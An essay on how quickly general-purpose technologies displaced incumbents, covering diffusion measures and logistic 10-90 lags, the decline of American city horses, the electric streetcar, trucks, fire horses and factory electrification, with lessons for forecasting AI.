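# How fast general-purpose technologies displaced what came before, and what that implies for AI

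## How the speed of displacement is measured

Economists and historians have tried since at least the 1930s to measure how long new technologies take to take over work from older technologies, animals or people. Their results matter for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because arguments about how soon AI will change the economy often rest on a few short stories about the past. In *Horses*, the closing minutes of a talk on AI, Jones says that the United States lost 90 percent of its horses between 1930 and 1950. The forecasters Tony Seba and James Arbib, whom rbregoff (2017) quotes in *Report Predicts the End of Individual Car Ownership*, say that Fifth Avenue in New York went from carriages to cars in thirteen years, with a single car in a photograph from Easter 1900 and a single horse in one from Easter 1913. A third story, which goes back to the economic historian Paul David and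 is retold on the blog Conversable Economist, is that factories took some forty years to gain from electricity.

Engines and electricity are both general-purpose technologies, which economists define by three traits. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and so lowers its users' costs, and makes new products and processes easier to invent. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out these traits in 1995, and Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) restate them in *General Purpose Technologies*. Jovanovic and Rousseau acknowledge that most technologies have each trait to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree. They found that electricity had spread more widely than information technology (IT), but that IT had improved much faster, with its price falling at least a hundred times as fast. General-purpose technologies also tend to need complementary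 investment, meaning spending on buildings, skills, procedures and further inventions, before they yield their benefits.

The incumbent is the older technology, animal or worker that did the job before. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users and uses. Adoption happens when a user starts to use the new technology, even if they keep the old one. Displacement is the fall in the incumbent's work or numbers. American farms show how much adoption and displacement can differ. In 1940, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor and no horses or mules. A farmer who bought a tractor but kept horses for other jobs had adopted the tractor and displaced only part of the horses' work.

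### When the clock starts

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter separated invention, innovation and diffusion, which Grübler (1996) illustrates with nuclear power in *Time for a Change*. The invention came in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed that a controlled chain reaction was possible. The innovation came about fifteen years later, when the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to generate commercial electricity. Diffusion took the next four decades, by the end of which more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20 percent of American electricity. The whole process took more than fifty years if counted from the Chicago reactor, but about forty if counted from Shippingport.

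Gaps of this size are common. Grübler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, in which fifteen to forty years typically passed between invention and innovation. Even after a product reaches the market, it may need further years of redesign and scaling up before sales take off. Bento reports that this formative phase lasts at least a decade on the more optimistic estimates, though it can be shorter for less disruptive innovations or when supply and demand are supported at the same time. AI has a similar gap between a system's success in a test and its deployment in real work.

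Measuring from a fixed level of use avoids the argument over which product was the first useful one. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electric era in 1894, when electricity supplied about 1 percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, and the same threshold gives 1971 for computers. They do not insist that 1 percent is the right figure, only that it be the same for both technologies. The choice of starting point can change a result by decades. The productivity gains of the 1920s came roughly fifty years after dynamos began to power lamps in the 1870s, but roughly thirty years after 1894. Jones dates the engine to 1700 and the collapse in horse numbers to 1930–1950, so displacement took 250 years counted from the engine, or twenty counted from the start of the collapse. Comparisons between countries measure the delay before a technology reaches a country, which Fink, Menéndez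 and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, found to have fallen from 50 years before 1950 to 15 after 2000.

### What to count

The traditional measure is the share of potential adopters who have adopted the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2013) note in *Technology Diffusion* that this measure counts a company the same whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. They therefore want measures that also include how intensively each adopter uses it. Card payments per person, for example, equal the share of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder. The share of people who hold a card can be close to its maximum while payments per cardholder are still rising.

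Studies of user shares generally find that diffusion follows an S-shaped path, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries and found that the S-shape typically disappears once the data include how intensively a technology is used. This is not very surprising, because a share of users cannot pass 100 percent, whereas the number of cars or kilometres flown per person has no such fixed limit.

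Which of two technologies spread faster can also depend on the measure. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that electricity spread much faster than computing among firms. Adoption had stopped accelerating by about 1905 for electricity, eleven years after their starting date, and by about 1997 for IT, twenty-six years after its starting date. Among households the two technologies spread at about the same pace, and nearly 70 percent of homes had electricity by year 35. The comparison between firms is rougher than the dates suggest, because it uses the share of horsepower in manufacturing for electricity and the share of computers and software in all capital for IT.

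Capacity share is the share of total working power, or of total work, that the new technology supplies. Its share of total horsepower is one example. Capacity share can differ greatly from the share of units when one machine does the work of many animals. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* gives about 3 million horses and mules on American farms in 1960, and Conversable Economist gives 4.5 million tractors for the same year. Tractors were therefore 60 percent of the units, but if each did the work of, say, ten animals, they supplied 94 percent of the pulling power.

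Measuring what happened to an older technology requires counting how much of it remains in use. For cars and non-farm horses in the United States, Grübler reports that a curve fitted to the changeover gives a period of twelve years, but that horses took nearly three decades to disappear from the roads. The number of cars kept growing after they had replaced the horses, and when the total grows, the newcomer's share can rise quickly even while many of the old kind remain. The longer period is the relevant one for a stable owner, or for a worker who faces a similar change.

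The last choice is whether to measure the stock, which is everything in use today, or the flow, which is what people newly buy, breed or hire in a year. The flow usually shifts first, though people may keep buying the old technology as its stock shrinks. Manuelli and Seshadri note that farmers kept investing in horses while the total number of horses fell. How quickly the stock follows the flow depends on how long things last. Grübler observes that horses and cars both have working lives of about ten to twelve years, and he suggests that this is why catalytic converters, too, took twelve years to spread through the American car fleet. If every buyer switches to a new machine on the same day, and the old machines last twelve years and have evenly spread ages, one-twelfth of the old machines wear out each year. The new machine then reaches 10 percent of the stock after 1.2 years and 90 percent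 after 10.8, almost ten years later.

### The logistic curve and the 10-90 lag

To compare technologies, researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve called the logistic:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(t − t50)))

Here p is the new technology's share as a fraction of its eventual share, t is the year, t50 is the year in which p reaches one half, and b sets how steep the curve is. Dividing p by 1 − p gives the odds of the new technology against the old, which equal exp(b(t − t50)). The natural logarithm of the odds is therefore b(t − t50), which rises in a straight line by b each year.

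The 10-90 lag is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 percent to 90 percent of its eventual share. At 10 percent the odds are 1/9, which the curve reaches ln 9 / b years before the midpoint. At 90 percent the odds are 9, which it reaches ln 9 / b years after the midpoint. The lag is the sum of the two:

10-90 lag = 2 ln 9 / b = ln 81 / b ≈ 4.39 / b

*Time for a Change* (Grübler 1995), the longer working-paper version of the essay, gives the same formula and adds that the rise from 1 percent to 50 percent takes about as long as the lag. The lag therefore leaves out a good part of the early history.

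Suppose that gas ovens bake 10 percent of a country's bread in year 0 and 30 percent in year 5, and that wood ovens bake the rest. The odds rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86. The natural logarithm of 3.86 is 1.35, and dividing by five years gives b = 0.27. The 10-90 lag is then 4.39 / 0.27, or about 16 years. On the same curve, gas ovens reached 1 percent about nine years before year 0, so a historian who starts there will report that they needed 25 years to reach 90 percent. If the country bakes three times as much bread in year 16 as in year 0, wood ovens still bake 30 loaves for every 90 they baked at the start. Their output has fallen by only two-thirds, even though gas has 90 percent of the trade.

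The calculation assumed that gas ovens would eventually bake all the bread. If some loaves always need a wood fire and gas can never take more than 60 percent, then the 30 percent reached in year 5 is the halfway point, b comes to 0.32, and the lag falls to under 14 years. The ceiling depends on scope, the range of tasks for which the new technology is good enough to replace the incumbent. Analysts can often check the ceiling once the displacement is over. Grübler's fitted curve for American canals, which has a lag of 31 years, levels off at about 4,000 miles, close to the true peak of 4,053 miles in 1851. While displacement is still under way, the ceiling is a guess, and errors in it cause errors in the estimated speed.

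A good fit to an S-curve also doesn't show what caused the delay. Comin and Mestieri list several mechanisms that produce this shape, including news spreading from existing users to new ones and differences between firms in the cost or profit of adopting. Manuelli and Seshadri obtain it from a model without any such obstacles, in which farmers choose the cheapest method each year as prices, wages and machines change. Historians need evidence beyond the curve to identify the bottleneck, the factor that limits the speed at a given time.

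### Benchmark lags

Manuelli and Seshadri collected 10-90 lags from earlier studies as background to their work on tractors. The table lists most of their figures alongside some of Grübler's, including two from his slides published by the National Academies.

| What spread | 10-90 lag, in years | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 21 innovations, on average | 15 | Manuelli and Seshadri, from Jovanovic and Lach |
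| 265 processes, most common range | 15 to 30 | Grübler |
| Hybrid corn | 4 to 12 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Colour television in place of black and white, United States | 15 | National Academies |
| Cars in place of horses, France and United Kingdom | 16 | National Academies |
| Basic oxygen furnaces in steelmaking | over 20 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
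| Steam locomotives | 54 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Railway network, United States | 55 | Grübler |
| Surfaced roads, United States | 64 | Grübler |

Manuelli and Seshadri write that most of the 265 processes fall in the range of 15 to 30 years, but Grübler says only that the largest number of them do, which is a weaker claim. The mean of his sample is 41 years, with a standard deviation of 42, because a minority of very slow changes stretches the distribution to two or three centuries. The sample also covers more than machines, including the spread of literacy, the fall in infant mortality and shifts between kinds of job.

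Individual figures can be unreliable too. The figure for diesel locomotives is 25 years, but Grübler's working paper gives 12 years for diesel and electric locomotives together as they replaced steam. The average for 21 innovations is 15 years, but an earlier version of the same research, Jovanovic and Lach's *Diffusion Lags and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1993), found that new products gained only 4.3 percent of their potential market each year. At an even pace, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 19 years. That four-year difference is small, but the twofold difference for locomotives is enough to change a forecast, and it probably reflects what the researchers counted more than what happened on the railways.

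Size explains some of the spread in the table. Grübler's slides give 20 to 70 years as the typical turnover time for whole systems, under ten for cheap and short-lived goods such as fashion gadgets, and more than 70 to 100 for infrastructure and settlements. Seed that farmers buy every year is near the fast end of this scale, and a railway network is near the slow end. A general-purpose technology is hard to place because it consists of many separate diffusions, some as quick as a new seed and others dependent on new buildings or networks.

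All the entries are technologies that succeeded, because a 10-90 lag exists only for something that reached a settled share. An invention that stalled at 2 percent of its possible users would not be listed. Grübler thinks a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of non-starters. His example is the wood-burning locomotive, whose sparks set fire to American towns and forests. Inventors and entrepreneurs registered more than a thousand patents for spark arresters in the nineteenth century without solving the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. Applying the 15-to-30-year range to a new technology assumes that it will succeed, and the list contains no information about how likely that is.

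Selection also distorts comparisons over time. A slow process that began recently has not finished, so the recent entries in any list are mostly quick ones. Grübler's average rate of change rises towards the present, and he warns in the working paper that this may be a statistical artefact for this reason. Selection also creates a bias in the other direction, because short-lived fashions are rarely studied. With more of them in the sample, he would expect the fastest processes to be the most common. Comin and Mestieri cite one study as evidence of a real acceleration. In it, Cox and Alm found that the time new products took to reach a quarter of their potential American users shortened over the twentieth century. However, the products were mostly consumer durables, and each had to reach a quarter of its market to be counted.

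## Horses in cities, from the railway to the motor truck, 1830 to 1930

The 90 percent decline in horses that Jones describes happened between 1930 and 1950, when most working horses in America lived on farms. City horses declined earlier, after multiplying for about seventy years alongside the steam engine. Counts of city horses are less complete than the farm census, but they are good enough to check the best-known stories about the change, including the one illustrated by the two photographs of Fifth Avenue.

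### Steam and the demand for horses

In early 1830, twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway between the two cities opened that September, and by 1833 only one daily coach was left. In 1831 the owner of one coach service predicted the "annihilation" of the trade, which was about right for coaches that competed directly with a railway.

Trains, however, ran only from station to station, so each extra ton they carried usually meant two short journeys by horse, one to the railway and one from it. *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (Morris, 2007) describes railways as much a complement to horses as a substitute for them, and adds that railway companies tended to own the largest fleets of horses in nineteenth-century cities. The historian F. M. L. Thompson found that the number of horses working in transport in Britain quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The total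 number of horses in England also kept growing, though more slowly than the population. London alone had between 300,000 and 400,000 horses at the turn of the century, according to *Horse Manure Fake News* (Jefferson, 2024).

The American figures show the same rise. *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), a US Department of Agriculture bulletin of census counts, gives about 1.5 million horses off farms in 1870 and 2.9 million in 1900. The human population also roughly doubled in those thirty years, so the number of off-farm horses per person hardly changed while the railway network spread across the continent. Morris reports that the number of teamsters, the drivers of horse-drawn wagons, rose by 328 percent in ten major cities over the same period, while their population rose by 105 percent. A Microsoft blog post on jobs that depended on horses gives just over 120,000 teamsters nationwide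 in 1870 and 368,000 in 1890.

Horses also began carrying ordinary people around cities, where almost everyone had walked until the nineteenth century. The omnibus, a large coach on a fixed route, reached American cities in the 1820s and 1830s, and by 1853 New York's omnibuses carried 120,000 passengers a day. Companies then put the vehicles on rails. These horsecars were 50 percent faster than omnibuses, and a horse could pull twice the load, so each hour of a horse's work produced up to three times as much passenger travel. If demand had stayed the same, the companies could have sold up to two-thirds of their horses.

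Fares fell, and ridership grew about tenfold. New York's omnibuses provided some 44 million rides in 1853. Morris gives 297 horsecar rides per New Yorker in 1890, or about 450 million rides that year in a city of 1.5 million people. The output of each horse had grown at most threefold, so by this rough estimate the companies needed at least three times as many horses as before.

Steam railways made horses more valuable by making long journeys cheaper while horses were still the only way to make the short ones. A locomotive needed its own track and a heavy load, so it was unsuitable for jobs such as delivering groceries.

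### The horsecar and the electric streetcar

Pulling horsecars was also the first large urban job that horses lost. Frank Sprague, an American engineer, opened the first large and successful electric streetcar system in Richmond, Virginia, in 1888. In 1890, according to the Census Bureau, American street railways still used horses or mules on 5,661 miles of track and electric motors on 1,262. By 1902, animal-powered track had fallen 95 percent, to 259 miles, and electric cars ran on about 21,900 miles.

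The ratio of electric to animal track rose from 0.22 to 85 in those twelve years. Its natural logarithm rose by 5.94, or 0.49 a year, which gives a 10-90 lag of about nine years. Two census dates are not enough to confirm that the change followed a logistic curve, but nine years is well below the 15 to 30 years most common in Grübler's sample. Horses were also displaced, because the mileage worked by animals collapsed. Electric companies built a great deal of new track, which alone would have raised their share without replacing any horses.

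The change was fast partly because few people had to agree to it. A street railway company owned its track, cars and stables, and could build or buy its own power supply. It had to invest heavily in generating stations, overhead wires and often stronger rails, but it also collected the savings, which were large. 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple*, an article from a podcast on design, explains that two animals pulled each car for a four-hour shift, so a company kept eight animals per car. At Morris's estimate of 3.8 tons of oats and hay per horse per year, one car required about 30 tons of feed annually, and the company had to store that feed and stable the animals on expensive city land.

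Streetcar horses also wore out quickly. Morris puts their life expectancy at barely two years, because owners found it cheaper to work a few animals to death than to keep more of them in good health. Even if the real figure was twice as high, a company that stopped buying horses would have lost most of them within a few years. An outbreak of horse flu in 1872 gave buyers another reason to look for an alternative. It killed about 5 percent of the city horses in the Northeast and left so many others unfit for work that streetcars stopped.

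New York City kept a few horsecars long after the rest of the country had given them up. According to Roka (2024), in *Mass Transit and Manure*, electric cars replaced them in 1917, after 84 years of service. Manhattan did not allow overhead trolley wires, so companies had to lay their power supply under the street, which was probably too expensive for lines with few passengers.

The number of horses in the country's towns rose despite the end of the horsecar. The census found 3.18 million horses off farms in 1910, 8 percent more than in 1900. Wagons still hauled freight through the streets, and growth in that work more than made up for the passenger work horses had lost.

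### The forecast of streets buried in manure

According to a popular story, *The Times* of London forecast in 1894 that manure would lie nine feet deep in the city's streets within about fifty years, and in 1898 an international planning conference in New York gave up on the problem after three of its ten scheduled days. Morris repeats both claims. The story is usually told to show that experts despaired of a problem that the motor car then solved.

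No one has found the article. *The Times* searched for it in 2018, and the closest match was a complaint about dust and mud from 8 June 1894. Jefferson found no evidence of the conference either, and notes that it would have taken place several years before the first recorded conferences on urban planning. The earliest mention he could find online is in a 2004 essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian think tank. 99% Invisible also told the story and has since added a correction.

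Horse manure was a real problem in cities. New York and Brooklyn had between 150,000 and 175,000 horses in 1880, and Morris's sources imply that they dropped three to four million pounds of manure a day. Farmers had once paid for it as fertiliser, but by the end of the century stable owners had to pay to have it taken away. Cities dealt with it mainly by cleaning the streets. George Waring reorganised New York's street sweeping in the 1890s, and other American cities copied him. Americans bought only 4,192 cars in 1900, so cars cannot have had much to do with the improvement. The story that cars solved the manure problem dates their effect too early and makes it look more sudden than it was.

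### Two photographs of Fifth Avenue

The photographs that Seba and Arbib use are genuine. The National Archives' *Fifth Avenue in New York City on Easter Sunday Morning* (1900) dates the first to 15 April 1900, and its original caption includes the words "note only one auto". The print comes from the files of the Bureau of Public Roads, the federal agency that promoted road building, and the caption refers to the traffic "of that period", so somebody probably wrote it years later to make the same comparison as Seba and Arbib. The second picture, on the *Fifth Avenue* page of the vintage-photograph site Shorpy, shows the avenue crowded with motor cars at Easter 1913.

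Both pictures show the Easter parade on one of the richest streets in America, where rich people went to be seen. The Bowery Boys, a site on New York history, describes the parade as the nearest thing the city had to a high-end fashion show, with dressmakers on the corners taking notes. In the 1910s the car became one more thing to show off. The families in the parade had owned carriages in 1900 and could afford to replace them as soon as a good car was on sale.

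Fifth Avenue was also unusual on working days. Its residents had kept streetcars out, according to The Henry Ford's *Horse-Drawn Omnibus on Fifth Avenue, New York City, circa 1900*, and the avenue relied on a single company's omnibuses. That company replaced its whole fleet with motor coaches in 1907, so one buyer's decision removed the avenue's horse-drawn public transport six years before the second photograph.

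The comparison leaves out freight wagons, which were unlikely to be on Fifth Avenue on a Sunday morning. Hauling freight was the main work that city horses still had. If New York's horse population fell evenly between the counts of 1910 and 1917, the city still had about 120,000 horses at Easter 1913, or 93 percent of the 1910 number. Baruch College's *Putting the Horse Before the Cart* says that horses worked throughout the city during the first two decades of the twentieth century, and that at the start of the century a firm on the college's present site called itself the largest supplier of horses in the world.

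Traffic counts partly support the photographs. Morris reports that counters in New York first recorded more cars than horses in 1912. But a count of passing traffic measures movement, so it is closer to a capacity share than to a count of animals. A car travels faster than a wagon and does not need to rest after a few hours, so it passes a street corner more often in a day. Cars could therefore outnumber horses in the traffic while most of the horses were still at work. The photographs show fairly accurately how fast wealthy New Yorkers changed their private transport, but they show little about the rest of the city.

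### How fast the horses went

Several bodies counted New York's horses, and their figures agree only roughly.

| Year | Horses in New York City | Who counted or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 128,224 | *Breeders' Gazette*, a livestock journal |
| 1917 | 108,036 | *Breeders' Gazette* |
| 1919 | 75,740 | *Breeders' Gazette* |
| 1920 | 56,000 | Census Bureau |
| 1924 | 50,053 | City health authorities |
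| 1931 | 22,156 | City health authorities |

The 1920 figure comes from the NYC Municipal Archives. *Horses on Wane in Cities*, a newspaper report of the time, credits the Census Bureau with the counts for the largest cities. The 1920 figure is for 1 January, only months after the journal's 1919 figure, but is almost 20,000 lower, so the two counts probably covered different sets of animals. The health authorities' figures, which TIME reported, come from a census taken as part of a campaign against house flies.

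Despite these discrepancies, the pattern is clear enough. The number of horses fell by 16 percent from 1910 to 1917, then by at least 30 percent in the next two or three years. By 1931 it was 83 percent below its 1910 level, so most of the displacement took about two decades, and it was still incomplete after twenty-one years. Grübler's figure of nearly three decades for non-farm horses to disappear from American roads fits these counts better than the thirteen years between the photographs.

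The decline looks faster in figures for the whole country. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode 2001), a study of the farm tractor, gives 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 0.38 million in 1925. By these figures, the number of city horses fell 89 percent in fifteen years, mostly in the last five.

The first of these figures includes mules. The census counted 3.18 million horses and about 270,000 mules off farms in 1910, or 3.45 million in all. By 1920 the number of horses had fallen by 46 percent, to 1.71 million, while the number of mules had risen by 40 percent, to about 378,000. Off-farm animals included those that worked in mines, and mules evidently still suited some of these jobs after trucks had begun to take over in the streets.

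The 1925 figure of 0.38 million is more doubtful. It is an estimate by a government economist, C. L. Harlan, which Olmstead and Rhode cite from a later book, and it does not fit well with the New York counts. New York had 4.0 percent of the country's off-farm horses in 1910 and 3.3 percent in 1920. If its share was still in that range in 1924, the city's 50,053 horses that year imply a national total of 1.2 to 1.5 million, three to four times the 1925 estimate.

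Later evidence also suggests that the 1925 estimate is too low. Olmstead and Rhode report that feeding off-farm horses and mules took 14 million acres of cropland in 1915 and 2 million in 1930. At about four acres per animal, the ratio implied by the earlier figures, 2 million acres would feed half a million animals. Scaling up New York's 1931 count by the city's share of the total gives a similar answer, between 0.55 and 0.7 million. Nothing suggests that the number of city horses rose in the late 1920s, so there were probably more than half a million in 1925. A fall of 80 to 85 percent from 1910 to 1930 is a safer summary than 89 percent by 1925.

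### Cars, trucks, roads and fuel

Federal registration figures show how many motor vehicles came into use over the same period. The last column of the table combines the census counts with the 1930 estimate, which is based on feed acreage.

| Year | Cars registered | Trucks registered | Horses and mules off farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | very few | 3.1 million |
| 1910 | 458,000 | 10,000 | 3.45 million |
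| 1920 | 8.1 million | 1.1 million | 2.1 million |
| 1930 | 23.0 million | 3.7 million | about 0.5 million |

Cars and trucks had very different effects on horses. By 1910 there were almost half a million cars, yet there were still slightly more off-farm horses than in 1900. By 1930 Americans had about seven times as many cars as there had been off-farm horses and mules at their peak, so most of these cars cannot have replaced a horse. The Henry Ford's *Horse-Drawn Vehicles in the City* notes that few city dwellers had owned a horse, because horses were expensive to keep. Car buyers were mainly people who had walked, taken the streetcar or stayed at home, so the spread of the car measures new travel more than displacement.

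The decline in horses followed the spread of trucks much more closely. Truck registrations nearly tripled between 1917 and 1920, from about 390,000 to 1.1 million, and New York's horse population fell fastest in those years. In 1920 the *Breeders' Gazette* reported that motor vehicles in Chicago had increased from 800 in 1911 to 19,550, while the city's work horses had dropped from 80,000 to 40,000. The 1911 vehicle figure is so low that the count must refer to trucks. If so, the city lost about two horses for each truck it gained. Other causes are possible, since wartime demand and the price of feed also changed in these years.

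Price explains much of the car's growth. Ford sold the Model T for about $850 at its introduction in 1908 and for less than $300 by the mid-1920s, after adopting the moving assembly line. National car sales had already risen from 4,192 in 1900 to 356,000 in 1912, the year before the assembly line started. According to Morris, observers at the time calculated that a car was cheaper to own and run than a horse-drawn vehicle. The value of horses fell in turn. In the USDA bulletin, officials complained in 1925 that they could hardly find comparable prices for horses and mules because the market had deteriorated, which they blamed on the enormous increase in motor vehicles.

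Roads delayed the car less than might be expected, because cities had begun to lay smooth asphalt before there were many cars to use it. A city driver in 1910 could therefore use a network that other people had paid for. Cyclists had also won legal changes in the 1890s that limited the power of cities to ban particular kinds of vehicle from the streets. Paving even put horses at a disadvantage, because iron horseshoes slipped on the new surfaces, especially when they were wet or frozen. Farmers and long-distance hauliers had to wait longer for good roads. Only about 7 percent of the mileage outside the towns was surfaced in 1904, and Grübler's 10-90 lag for surfaced roads is 64 years.

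Fuel supply did little to slow the spread of the car. Refineries already produced gasoline as a by-product of making lamp oil, and general stores sold it in cans before filling stations became common. In this respect the car was easier to introduce than the electric streetcar, which could not run until someone had built a power station.

For freight, the bottleneck was more likely the truck itself. Morris describes motor vehicles replacing horses one function at a time, with freight last, in the 1920s. A truck's main advantage is speed, which matters little when it spends most of the day parked while the driver carries parcels to the door. In November 1929, according to The Hatching Cat, a blog on the history of New York's animals, the Brooklyn postmaster wanted to hire 200 horse-drawn vehicles for the Christmas mail downtown, where traffic was slow, and in residential areas. The work still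 suited a horse and wagon, but he could find horses only at laundries, because nearly all the other firms that used to keep them had switched to motor vehicles.

### The forecast for fire horses

New York's fire commissioner, Rhinelander Waldo, argued for motor engines in a newspaper article of 19 February 1911, which the site Sunday Magazine reprints on its page *Motorizing The Fire Department*. The article predicted that no fire horses would be left in Greater New York within five or six years.

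The fire department had good reasons to switch to motor engines. The best horse-drawn engines covered a mile in five minutes, or 12 miles an hour, and slowed down over longer distances. A motor engine would do at least 20 miles an hour over any distance. Most rescues depended on a margin of seconds, and the department considered it an outstanding year when it cut three seconds from its response time. Motor engines would also free the firemen who had to stay in the street to watch the horses, adding 15 percent to the strength of each company.

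By this forecast, the last fire horse should have retired by February 1917. The horses made their final run in December 1922, almost twelve years after the article and about twice as long as the commissioner had allowed. He correctly predicted which technology would replace the horses, but he was off by almost six years on the date, even though his own department chose the equipment.

The First World War cannot account for the whole delay, because the United States did not enter it until April 1917, after the deadline had passed. Money is a more plausible cause. A streetcar company that bought electric cars recovered the cost through lower running expenses and fares from additional riders. A fire department that bought motor engines saved lives and buildings, but it had to ask the city for the money while it still had working engines and trained horses. Both were single buyers with full control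 of their equipment, but the streetcar companies had the stronger financial reason to change, and they changed faster.

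## Electric motors in factories, 1880 to 1930

Factories first used electric motors in 1883, but motors did not supply half of their power until the end of the First World War, or three-quarters until the late 1920s. American street railways, by contrast, replaced nearly all their horses with electric motors in about a dozen years. The delay in factories is a standard example of a technology whose benefits come only after complementary investment, largely because Paul David used it in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. But more recent studies of particular industries and factories found that owners who installed motors benefited quickly.

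### The factory with a single engine

Devine (1982), in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, used engineering journals of the period to reconstruct how factories drove their machines. In a typical factory of 1880, one water wheel or steam engine turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked these line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts linked the countershafts to the machines. In buildings with several floors, belts carried power up through holes in the ceilings. Fire could spread through the holes, so owners often enclosed the belts in costly towers.

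Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft or engine could stop a room or the entire factory. Engineers estimated that turning the shafts alone took a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. The estimates vary so much partly because friction stayed nearly constant, so it took a larger share of the power when few machines were working. Large plants had thousands of feet of shafting and belts, and machine operators spent part of each day filling oilers and adjusting belts.

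### From one motor to many

At first, owners used a motor simply to turn the old shafts, which mainly suited small workshops. In an 1891 lecture, the electrical engineer Louis Bell reported that small steam engines burned seven to ten pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, while engines of 500 horsepower or more needed as little as 1.5 pounds. The efficiency of electric motors varied little with size. By his figures, a workshop could buy five horsepower of electricity for the daily wage of the man who would have tended its engine. Printers and clothing makers also wanted clean, steady power.

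Owners of large factories already had efficient engines, so they gained little from electric motors unless they could bring in cheap water power from a distance. At Taftville in Connecticut, a textile mill bought motors to use power from a dam upriver. The motors replaced the mill's engines, but nothing changed on the factory floor, where two of them ran 1,700 looms through the existing shafts. A shoe factory in Maine still worked this way in 1962.

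In the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. They could then switch off any group that was not in use, which saved power because even the busiest tools stood idle for at least a quarter of working hours. The Morris Safe Company opened a group-drive plant in 1895 and estimated that the plant burned 20 to 25 percent less coal than its old shop, which had about the same number of tools. A breakdown stopped only one group of machines. Insurers charged many owners less because the floors no longer needed holes for belts.

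Group drive still wasted much of the power. In one test in 1895, a single motor drove seven lathes and a grindstone, and the short shafts took between 56 and 88 percent of the power. But fuel for generating electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the total cost of production, so even a large saving in coal hardly changed that cost.

The last step, unit drive, put a separate motor on each machine. The US Government Printing Office found that unit drive used 12 percent less electricity per impression than group drive with thirteen presses running, and about 40 percent less with five running. The pressroom's output also rose by 15 percent, which the office valued at $45,000 and considered far more important than the power saved. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

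Output rose mainly because managers could put machines wherever the work required. Material could move steadily from one machine to the next, and with no shafts or belts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that buildings could be lighter, since their walls no longer had to support the shafting, and could spread out over a single storey. Owners could get some of these benefits in an old building, as the Printing Office did when it fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. But owners of multi-storey buildings had to build a new factory to get the full benefit.

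Unit drive was also expensive. A motor serving a group of machines had to meet only their average load plus a margin, because they rarely all needed full power at once. A motor serving one machine had to meet that machine's highest load, so unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity. Toolmakers also had to adapt their products. In 1901 they did not generally build machine tools for direct connection to a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their product lines. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric, which sold motors, thought it was difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions.

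### How fast electricity spread

Devine, in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), calls the shift to electric motors perhaps the fastest and most complete change in energy use of the period. Steam engines provided around 80 percent of the power capacity for driving machines at the turn of the century. In 1929, some 45 years after electric motors were first used in a factory, they provided about 78 percent. The table gives shares calculated from the census figures in Devine's earlier report, and gas and oil engines make up the remainder.

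| Year | Total capacity, million horsepower | Steam, driving machines directly | Water, driving machines directly | Electric motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5.8 | 78% | 21% | under 1% |
| 1899 | 9.9 | 81% | 13% | 5% |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 65% | 7% | 25% |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 41% | 3% | 53% |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 18% | 1% | 78% |
| 1939 | 52.1 | 11% | 1% | 86% |

Electric motors' share levelled off at about 86 percent, where it stood in both 1939 and 1954. It reached a tenth of that ceiling in about 1902 and nine-tenths just before 1929, a 10-90 lag of roughly 26 years. This lag is near the upper end of the most common range in Grübler's sample and about three times that of the electric streetcar. Counting from the first factory motor in 1883 would add almost twenty years.

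Published figures for electric motors' share of factory drive in 1900 differ by a factor of two. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article written after David's death, gives his figure of under 5 percent. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, a study of North Carolina, gives 10 percent in the abstract and "less than ten percent" in the text. The underlying evidence is the same, because Damron's chart uses Devine's series. Motors accounted for 475,000 of 9.85 million horsepower in 1899, or 4.8 percent. By 1904 they had 1.5 million horsepower, which would be about 11 percent if total capacity grew steadily between the censuses. On that assumption, the share was probably nearer 6 percent in 1900 and passed 10 percent in about 1903. Most of these early motors ran on electricity that the factories generated, and motors running on purchased electricity made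 up less than 2 percent of capacity in 1899.

Electric motors gained share long before steam engines declined much. The capacity of steam engines that drove machines directly fell only 4 percent, from 12.0 million horsepower in 1909 to 11.5 million in 1919, while the electric share more than doubled. Including the steam engines that manufacturers used to run their own generators, factories had slightly more steam-engine capacity in 1919 than in 1909. Direct-drive capacity did not fall quickly until the 1920s, when it dropped 40 percent.

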